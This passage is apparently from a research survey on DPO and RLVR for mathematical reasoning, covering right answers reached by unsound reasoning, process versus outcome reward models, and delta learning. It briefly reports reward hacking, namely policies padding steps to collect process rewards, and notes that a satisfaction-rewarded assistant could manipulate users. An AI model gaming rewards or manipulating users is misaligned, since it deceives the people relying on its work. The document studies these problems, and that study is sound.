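This matters more for current reasoning models, which often try an approach, abandon it and start again. An abandoned attempt may have been sensible and may contain no false statements, so the idea of a correct opening followed by a first error describes their traces poorly. The solutions in these experiments were much simpler. The 87 that Lu and colleagues checked by hand had about four steps each.

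Completions also take far more compute for long traces, because there are more points to start from and more text to generate from each one. With eight completions per step, an eight-step solution requires about as much new text as 28 full solutions. A 200-step trace requires about as much as 800 full traces, each 25 times as long. Using a language model to judge the steps avoids generating these completions, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* mentions one method that judges long traces this way before training with a step-level DPO loss. The model must then classify each dead end as a mistake or a reasonable part of the search.

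## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Suppose a model has to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20. It writes: "The length and width add up to 10. The options are 1 × 9 = 9, 2 × 8 = 16, 3 × 7 = 21, 4 × 6 = 24 and 5 × 5 = 25, so the largest area is 25." The answer and every multiplication are right, but the solution covers only whole-number sides, and the sides could also be fractions, such as 4.7 and 5.3. A sound solution would write the sides as 5 + d and 5 − d, which gives an area of 25 − d², largest when d is 0.

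An answer checker accepts both solutions, so either can become the chosen response in a preference pair. How much this matters depends on how often right answers come from unsound reasoning, and on whether training on many problems removes that reasoning.

### Six kinds of flaw

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning on final answers. Four annotators read the model's solutions that reached correct answers on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems, and sorted the flaws they found into six types.

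| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Checking that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming it for every n | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writing the correct x = 1003 after some confused work, with no justification | 21 |
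| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant mistake | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The rectangle solution generalizes from a few cases. The pencil solution with two cancelling errors, from earlier, is a numerical coincidence.

Miracle steps suggest that a model can sometimes produce an answer without deriving it. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers on one benchmark, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. The correct answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of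 problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

Mang and colleagues think that the model memorized some of the answers during pre-training, although they acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. The model may also have estimated some answers. For one problem with the answer 809, its candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a good estimate than a clear memory.

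### The first controlled comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison between training on final answers and training on reasoning. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error is the share of correct final answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

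For each of ten models, human annotators measured trace error by looking for major mistakes in 200 solutions that had correct answers. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

In the version trained most directly on outcomes, the model started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions with right answers, then repeated the sampling and fine-tuning. They trained the process-based version on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and answered by majority vote.

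Other versions used a reward model to choose among the 96 solutions, and some also used it to select solutions for further training. The outcome-trained reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the process-trained one learned from human labels on each step. The table shows the main results, with trace error given as a range. The lower end counts only mistakes that both annotators found, and the upper end counts mistakes that either one found.

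| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
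| Outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Human solutions, then process-trained reward model | Process-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |
| Human solutions, then outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |

Without a reward model, the outcome-based model and the model trained on human solutions had nearly the same final-answer error, 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the outcome-based model's right answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the other model. With 200 solutions per model, the standard error of that 8-point difference is roughly 3.6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Disagreement among the annotators creates more doubt, since the two models' ranges overlap between 7.9% and 18.0%.

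Uesato and colleagues report a trace error of at least 12.4% for training directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for what they call their best process-based method. Using the outcome-trained reward model to select the training solutions reduced trace error to 5.5%. The difference between 3.8% and 5.5% is too small to rank those two methods.

The 12.4% applies only to models that had seen no human solutions beyond the five examples in the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on human solutions before training it on final answers, the outcome-trained reward model could choose solutions with a trace error of 3.7%. With majority voting, adding the final-answer training lowered final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%. Trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that outcome training leaves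 unsound reasoning in place than that it makes sound reasoning worse. Most developers fine-tune on worked solutions before preference training, so the results for the fine-tuned model are closer to current practice.

Trace error includes meaningless statements as well as bad logic. In one example, the model correctly calculates that someone who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time uses 12 masks in two days. The annotators marked the solution as wrong because it contains the meaningless phrase "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

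The outcome-trained reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer and comparing it. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

None of these models were trained with DPO, but the problem with the labels also applies to it, because DPO pairs built by an answer checker treat sound and unsound solutions alike if they reach the right answer. The size of the trace error doesn't carry over, because Uesato and colleagues only made right solutions more likely. DPO also makes wrong solutions less likely, which could discourage a bad method that often fails. DPO has no separate reward model, so it can benefit from a reward model that has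 learned to judge steps only if developers use that model to choose the pairs.

### Whether process reward models keep their advantage

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. In their large-scale experiment, they fine-tuned two reward models from the base version of GPT-4. They trained the process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K and the outcome reward model on the final answers of 100 solutions per problem. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

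For each of 500 MATH problems, a process reward model and an outcome reward model each chose one solution from as many as 1,860 candidates. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with 20 steps at 0.98 each would score 0.67. Its choices had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead widened as the number of candidates grew.

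The advantage also held on 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. The process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On a set this small, the 9-point lead over the outcome reward model amounts to about 21 questions.

The two large models learned from different data. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many solutions, while the step labels concentrated on convincing solutions with wrong answers. The small-scale experiment gives cleaner evidence for step labels because it used the same solutions for every kind of label. It also found that a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which helps explain why Uesato and colleagues had found similar final-answer errors with the two kinds of label.

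Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. The process reward model's 78.2% therefore shows that it was better at finding right answers, but not how many of those answers had sound reasoning. PRM800K contains relatively few solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, because only 14.2% of its labelled solutions reach the right answer.

Later work disputes how well process reward models generalize. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that language models prompted to critique each step did better. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* reports that outcome reward models generalize clearly better than process reward models, because final-answer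 labels transfer easily between subjects.

Some process reward models may barely judge the process. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) looked at where such models give their lowest score, which largely decides how they rank solutions. For four public models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of cases, which suggests that they mostly judge the final answer. One of the four was a Math-Shepherd model, whose step labels come from final answers. The paper's own models did this much less often, so the problem seems to lie in how developers train process reward models. Testing a reward model by having it choose the best of many solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, can't reveal the problem, because a model that judges only final answers can also do well. The paper recommends also testing whether a reward model can locate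 errors.

Mang and colleagues tested how well models detect unsound reasoning behind right answers. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the flawed solutions and rarely flags sound ones. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored 0.38, and a 4-billion-parameter language model given a description of the six flaws scored 0.55. A model that graded each solution against a list of criteria specific to that problem scored 0.69.

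A policy can also learn to exploit a process reward model. The survey warns that models can collect step rewards by writing long but empty steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* gives some support for this. Of the conditions it tested, training a small model on process rewards alone gave the highest accuracy (64%, compared with 33% for the base model), but it also produced solutions whose length differed most from the reference solutions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the weakness that answer checkers had removed, and proposes checking each step with a program instead. *LeanPRM* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses the proof language Lean to label steps, then trains a model on those labels to check proofs in ordinary language.

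Good step labels can produce a better reward model, but a model that scores every step may still evaluate reasoning poorly. This matters for DPO whenever developers use such a model to choose preference pairs.

### Measurements in newer models

Stronger models still sometimes reach right answers by wrong reasoning. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) graded the answers and solutions of several models on 50 problems. The last column of the table shows the trace error, which is the share of right answers that were reached by unsound reasoning.

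| Model | Right and sound | Right but unsound | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 23 | 3 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| o1-preview | 30 | 2 | 6% |

The counts are too small to rank the middle three models. Mixtral's four right answers show how a model can answer correctly without being able to solve the problem. Some questions ask whether something is possible, so a model can correctly answer "No" for the wrong reason. *Self-Explore* (2024), which uses DPO on outcome labels as a baseline, warns of the same problem with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

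Mang and colleagues tested four stronger models on 32 unusually difficult questions. Their 4-billion-parameter model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of the questions correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, a trace error of 14%. The trace error was 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (8 of 27 correct answers), 42% for Claude 4 Sonnet (11 of 26) and 48% for o4-mini (12 of 25).

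These rates would be much lower on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions that invite unsound solutions. They are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 running from about 4% to 32%. All four models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. But they show that a model can solve nearly all of a set of hard problems and still give faulty reasoning for some of them.

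Proof grading is a stricter test because the grader has to read the whole argument. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) graded solutions to olympiad problems as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and calculated how many solutions with a correct final answer were fully correct. It concluded that judging by final answers alone grossly overestimates a model's reasoning ability. Models were more likely to argue from examples or by trial and error when a problem had a final answer. On such problems, a model can find the answer and skip the proof, as in the rectangle example.

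Sampling more solutions makes the overestimate worse. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models of up to 72 billion parameters and had people check the reasoning. Neither sampling many solutions nor searching step by step with a process reward model did much to reduce the share of false positives, meaning right answers with flawed reasoning. Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer, was the measure most prone to false positives.

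Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer through sound reasoning and a 5% chance of reaching it through unsound reasoning. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is 98%, but the chance of at least one sound solution is only 47%. On average, five out of six right answers are unsound. Developers using DPO often sample many solutions to a hard problem to get at least one right answer. If the model can rarely solve the problem properly, the chosen responses may be mostly unsound.

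The rates in these studies are not comparable because each study counted different things as flaws. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Mang and colleagues treated irrelevant mistakes as a separate type of flaw, and Uesato and colleagues counted only major mistakes. The rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o was poor at finding flaws when Wang and colleagues tested it against human annotators, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.90 in Mang and colleagues' tests.

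### The evidence closest to DPO

No published study seems to have measured how often a model trained with DPO on outcome labels reaches right answers by wrong reasoning, though two come fairly close. Measuring this would require training one model on several sets of preference pairs, sampling new solutions, and having people check the reasoning behind the right answers.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, trained models with DPO plus a supervised fine-tuning term, using pairs chosen either by the final answer or by the quality of the reasoning. They sampled 20 responses to each problem in RewardBench 2, a test collection for reward models. Their reasoning score combines the model's confidence, the relevance of its reasoning to the question and answer, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model's score for the text's coherence. The table shows accuracy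 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two mathematics benchmarks.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.8% | 39.6% |
| Right answer against wrong answer | 89.5% | 43.4% |
| Best against worst reasoning, any answers | 91.8% | 48.4% |
| Best against worst reasoning, both answers right | 91.7% | 46.6% |
| Random pairs, both answers right | 90.2% | 42.0% |

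Pairs of right answers improved accuracy more when the researchers ranked the responses by their reasoning than when they paired them at random. However, the reasoning-based method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of 20 responses, while the answer-based method takes any right response and any wrong one. The reward model used for the coherence score is also much larger than the model being trained. Part of the gain probably comes from these differences rather than from judging the reasoning.

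Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count right answers with flawed reasoning, and found far fewer in the pairs chosen by the reasoning score. But they counted them in the training data, not in what the models wrote after training. A false argument can also be confident, relevant and coherent, so these qualities don't establish that a step is correct.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured the outputs of models trained with DPO, though not on outcome labels. Their models translate a problem into formal statements and send them to Z3, a program that checks whether the statements can all be true together. A solution could be the chosen response only if it had the right answer and at least one meaningful Z3 check based on the problem. The rejected responses included solutions with the right answer but only weak formal support.

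After supervised fine-tuning on the accepted solutions, DPO increased the share of answers that were both right and backed by a formal check for all three model sizes (4, 9 and 27 billion parameters). Accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1 percentage point, from 96.0% to 97.0% for the smallest model and from 98.9% to 99.5% for the largest. DPO can therefore strengthen the support for an answer when the preference pairs are chosen to favor that support. The experiment doesn't test DPO with final-answer labels. Ganguly and colleagues point out that Z3 checks only the statements it receives, so a model can prove the right answer from a mistranslated version of the problem.

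The clearest evidence that the label itself matters comes from reinforcement learning. Mang and colleagues trained one model with PPO on final answers and another on a score for the whole solution. A reward model gave this score by grading the reasoning against criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 with the first model to 50 with the second, skipped preconditions from 232 to 113, and unproved assumptions from 213 to 167. Irrelevant mistakes rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the second model's solutions were longer and more detailed.

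On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This kind of score covers a whole response, so developers could use it to choose DPO pairs without labeling individual steps. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the benefit of the criteria from that of learning from a stronger model. Human reviewers found no sign that Gemini favored the model trained on the criteria.

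### Whether varied problems remove unsound methods

One reply is that training on varied problems may remove unsound methods without any check on the reasoning. The method used in the rectangle solution is a good candidate for removal this way. Suppose the next problem asks for the largest rectangular pen that 18 metres of fence can enclose against a wall, with fence on three sides. Trying whole-number widths of 3, 4, 5 and 6 metres gives areas of 36, 40, 40 and 36 square metres, so the method gives 40, but the correct answer is 40.5, with a width of 4.5 metres.

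Whether DPO then favours the sound method depends on how often each method succeeds. Suppose a model uses the sound method with probability $q$ and the unsound one otherwise, and that they reach the right answer with probabilities $s$ and $u$. A random pair of a right and a wrong solution favours the sound method if the right solution used it and the wrong one didn't. The number of such pairs for every pair that favours the unsound method is

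$$\frac{q s \cdot (1-q)(1-u)}{(1-q) u \cdot q (1-s)} = \frac{s(1-u)}{u(1-s)}$$

The model's initial preference $q$ cancels, which leaves only the two success rates:

| Sound method succeeds | Unsound method succeeds | Pairs favouring the sound method, for each pair favouring the unsound one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 81 |
| 90% | 80% | 2.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.43 |

The reply works well when the unsound method usually fails, as in the first row. In the last row, the model makes so many mistakes carrying out the sound method that training pushes it towards the unsound one. This is most likely on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where recalling or estimating an answer may succeed more often than deriving it. RLVR with the same answer checker has the same weakness, because it also favours whichever method gets more right answers.

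The calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish problems where the unsound method works from those where it fails. If it can, it may learn to use the method only where it works. For an ordinary rectangle with a perimeter divisible by 4, trying whole-number sides always gives the right maximum area, because the best rectangle is a square with whole-number sides. A model that learned this would answer every such problem correctly without learning the proof.

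Some of the six flaws are also much easier to expose than others. Cancelling matching digits, as in 16/64, gives the right result for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numbers, excluding those that cancel a final zero, so a wide range of fractions would quickly discourage it. But a model that checks three cases and assumes the pattern continues gets the right answer whenever it does, as it usually does in competition problems. Similarly, a model that assumes the largest triangle is equilateral gets the right answer on problems where that is always true. Problems in which the obvious pattern fails would help, but only if developers deliberately include enough of them.

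*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) provides the main empirical evidence for the reply. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, RLVR improved on the base models at every number of attempts tested, up to 1,024, and correct reasoning became more common from early in training. The paper acknowledges that checking so much reasoning by hand is difficult.

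That result is compatible with a high trace error, because a model can give more sound solutions just by giving more right answers. In the ten-solution example, training raised the share of sound solutions from 40% to 67%, but a third of the right answers were unsound both before and after. To show that varied problems remove unsound methods, a study would have to find that trace error fell.

Varied problems don't help if a model doesn't need its written reasoning to find the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained models with RLVR on a range of reasoning tasks. On some, accuracy improved, but a separate model could rarely recover the answer from the written reasoning. The paper's explanation is that the models could already solve many of these tasks without writing out any steps, so training could raise accuracy without improving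 the steps.

Uesato and colleagues expected outcome labels to encourage sound reasoning more in mathematics than in most other fields, because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong. But an assistant rewarded for its users' reported satisfaction can raise its score by manipulating them, and this might still work with a wider variety of users.

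## What preference pairs teach besides correctness

DPO can make a model better at mathematics even if no one checks the answers. Developers can give the same problem to a larger and a smaller model, mark the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, and train on the pair whether or not either answer is right. In some of these pairs, the chosen answer is wrong and the rejected one is right. The method relies on the larger model's responses being better on average, and in some experiments it has worked even when both models were weaker than the one being trained.

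### Learning from the gap between two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between two responses (the delta) can improve a model even if neither response is better than what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning can't do this because it moves the model towards the chosen response, which makes the model worse if that response is worse than its own.

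The researchers first tested the idea on an easily counted trait, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average before training. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it hardly changed.

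The DPO loss explains why the model can overshoot like this. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, consider data in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If these models give a response the probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Setting DPO's implicit reward equal to this, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, gives the best policy:

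$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose responses differ only in whether they check the calculation at the end. The larger model, which writes the chosen responses, does this 60% of the time, the smaller model, which writes the rejected ones, 40%, and the model in training 80%. With β at 1, training multiplies the probability of checked responses by 1.5 and that of unchecked ones by 0.67. After rescaling, the model in training checks its calculations 90% of the time, more often than either of the other two. Imitating the larger model would have pulled it down towards 60%. But the result would be the same if the responses differed only in their use of bullet points, because training amplifies any habit that is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

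Geng and colleagues found a similar but smaller contrast on real tasks. They removed the responses of stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. In another experiment, training the same model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average to 64.3. Reversing these pairs lowered the average to 63.2.

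### The Tülu 3 comparison

The large-scale test used the training recipe of Tülu 3, an openly documented model family from 2024. Its developers had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the responses with those of two small models from the same family, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. The table shows the scores after DPO alongside those of the larger model itself.

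| Training pairs | Chosen model: GSM8K | Chosen model: MATH | After DPO: GSM8K | After DPO: MATH | After DPO: average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | several models | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 63.1 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 39.6 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
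| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 41.6 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |

Training on pairs that preferred the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's matched the original recipe, with an average of 63.4 against 63.0. Pairs from the same two Qwen models also raised another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from a score of 50.0 to 55.0, matching the 54.8 it reached with its original preference data.

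The MATH results are poor evidence that a model can learn from weak responses, because all three chosen models were better at MATH than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. GSM8K is a better test because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost 10 points lower than Tülu on it. Training Tülu to prefer that model's responses to those of an even weaker model still raised Tülu's GSM8K score by 3.8 points.

Geng and colleagues then formed all 21 possible pairs from seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after training rose with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training made the model worse in two cases despite a positive gap. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely in these cases.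 The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than the trained model's own. Likelihood displacement may therefore limit delta learning when both responses are strong.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Training can improve the student if

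$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.2 and a student at 0.8, $n$ has to stay below 0.135. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and $n$ is close to zero, so most pairs of teachers will help. For a student at 0.95 the limit drops to 0.031, so a strong student has less room for shared errors. Language models that learned from much of the same text may well share errors, which makes the guarantee less reassuring for them than for random vectors.

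### Reasoning traces in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, applied delta learning to long reasoning traces. Qwen3-32B generated the chosen traces, and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected ones. After supervised fine-tuning on many reasoning traces, further fine-tuning on the Qwen3-32B traces alone made the Olmo model worse, while DPO on pairs containing those same traces improved it. The best results came from DPO followed by RLVR.

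In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested the released Olmo 3 models at each stage. They also trained their own model on the Olmo 3 preference data, so their scores show how the same kind of pair affected two different models.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | After DPO | After DPO and RLVR | Instella-MoE, fine-tuned | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
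| AIME 2024 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.3 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 43.0 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 77.3 | 90.4 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| Average of 12 tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.7 |

For Olmo 3, DPO added only half a point to the average, and the later RLVR stage added 2.2 points. On mathematics, DPO had little effect except on AIME 2025, which has just 30 problems. But the individual changes were similar in the two models. Both gained about 2 points on AIME 2025 and 3 to 5 on programming, and lost about 4.5 on instruction following. The same pattern is unlikely to appear twice by chance alone, so the preference pairs probably had real effects, some of them unwanted.

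Instella-MoE also shows that DPO can fail for a reason unrelated to the labels. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small networks called experts. When Liu and colleagues first ran DPO, the loss converged but the model's benchmark scores fell. The same recipe did not lower the scores of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

They suspected load balancing, which uses two mechanisms to keep the router from overusing a few experts. Its settings suited the earlier training stages, but DPO's peak learning rate was 1,250 times lower than fine-tuning's. With load balancing on, 54% of tokens went to a different top expert after DPO. Turning it off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then produced the gains in the table. Without this fix, the experiment would have looked like evidence against delta learning, or against DPO for reasoning in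 general.

### Right and wrong answers in all four combinations

If DPO worked mainly by teaching a model which answers are right, training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones should make it worse. *Decomposing the Delta* tested this prediction on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that already averaged about 71.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The researchers took the smaller Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems and built four sets of preference pairs: right preferred to wrong, right to right, wrong to wrong, and wrong to right.

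Accuracy on mathematics rose with every set of preference pairs. Training the model to prefer right solutions to wrong ones gave the highest score, 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong solution to another gave the lowest, 71.9%. Training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones gave a score between the two. The paper concludes that correctness is part of what the model learns, but not the main part, and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning.

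The differences are too small to support such a strong claim. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained on the same pairs again. Given the sizes of the seven benchmarks, noise from sampling the answers could alone give each average a standard error of up to about 0.7 points, compared with gains of 0.8 to 1.9. All four gains are also measured against the same score for the original model, so if that score happened to be a little low, every combination would appear to help. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which favours lucky scores.

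On tests of other sciences, the original model averaged about 56.7%. Models trained on the two sets in which the rejected solution was wrong averaged 57.1% and 57.3%, while those trained on the two sets in which it was right averaged 56.6% and 56.7%. The paper suggests that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer better than learning to imitate correct solutions. The scores fit this, but the differences are again about half a point.

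Even if all four gains are real, they don't establish that the model learned from better reasoning. The paper does not report whether the chosen solutions in the wrong-over-right pairs were better reasoned than the rejected ones, and on average they were probably worse. If the model improves whether right or wrong solutions are preferred, the cause could be something all four sets share, such as practice on mathematics problems or the style of Nemotron-4B. Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs, by contrast, lowered performance, as one would expect if the direction of the preference mattered. Still, a gain of one or two points after DPO on right-over-wrong pairs may not come from the outcome labels.

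The same paper has stronger evidence that DPO doesn't need an answer checker. The researchers trained Nemotron-8B on pairs with s1-7B's solution as the preferred response and s1-3B's as the rejected one, without checking any answers (s1 is a family of open reasoning models). They also trained it on a set of solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, with right answers preferred to wrong ones. The two sets improved the model's math performance by similar amounts, although fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions alone made the model worse.

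Using a stronger model for the chosen solutions, while keeping s1-3B for the rejected ones, made little further difference in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and programming. The researchers attribute the small gain in mathematics to Nemotron-8B already being good at it. The model scored 91.2% on MATH-500 before training, so the benchmarks left little room for improvement.

### Choosing pairs by the quality of their reasoning

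*Decomposing the Delta* also tested whether some pairs teach more than others. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rated each reasoning trace from 1 to 5 on correct use of the information in the problem, sensible overall strategy, step coherence, accurate calculation, and freedom from padding. Step coherence means that each step follows validly from the one before. The model deducted points for unjustified leaps and unexplained numbers, so the coherence rating comes close to measuring soundness.

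The researchers started with 16,500 preference pairs, each with a solution from s1-32B as the preferred response and one from s1-3B as the rejected response. For each quality, they selected the pairs with the largest gap and trained Nemotron-8B on 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 of them. Training on the full set raised average accuracy on four hard mathematics benchmarks from about 56% to 60%. Sets of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that result, and sets of 1,000 improved accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Selecting by step coherence was the most consistent method, giving the best or nearly the best result in most comparisons.

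This result is useful for developers who want to train on less data, but it is weaker evidence of what the model learned. The paper compares the selected pairs with the full set, not with a random sample of the same size, so 5,000 pairs chosen at random might have worked as well. The qualities also overlap. Of the 1,000 pairs with the largest gap in step coherence, 87% were also among the 1,000 with the largest gap in strategy.

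The selection also doesn't separate reasoning from correctness. On MATH-500, s1-32B scores 92.6% and s1-3B scores 61.0%, so many pairs with a large gap in coherence probably contain one right and one wrong answer. A cleaner test would select by step coherence only among pairs in which both answers are right. The judge also rated only the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model's steps became more coherent.

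### Habits that come with the stronger model

A fixed pair of models makes it easy for DPO to learn the wrong lesson. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one superficial feature, such as a boxed answer, predicts which response is the chosen one. If the two models use the feature in shares $p_C$ and $p_R$ of their responses, the accuracy of this prediction is

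$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_C - p_R|$$

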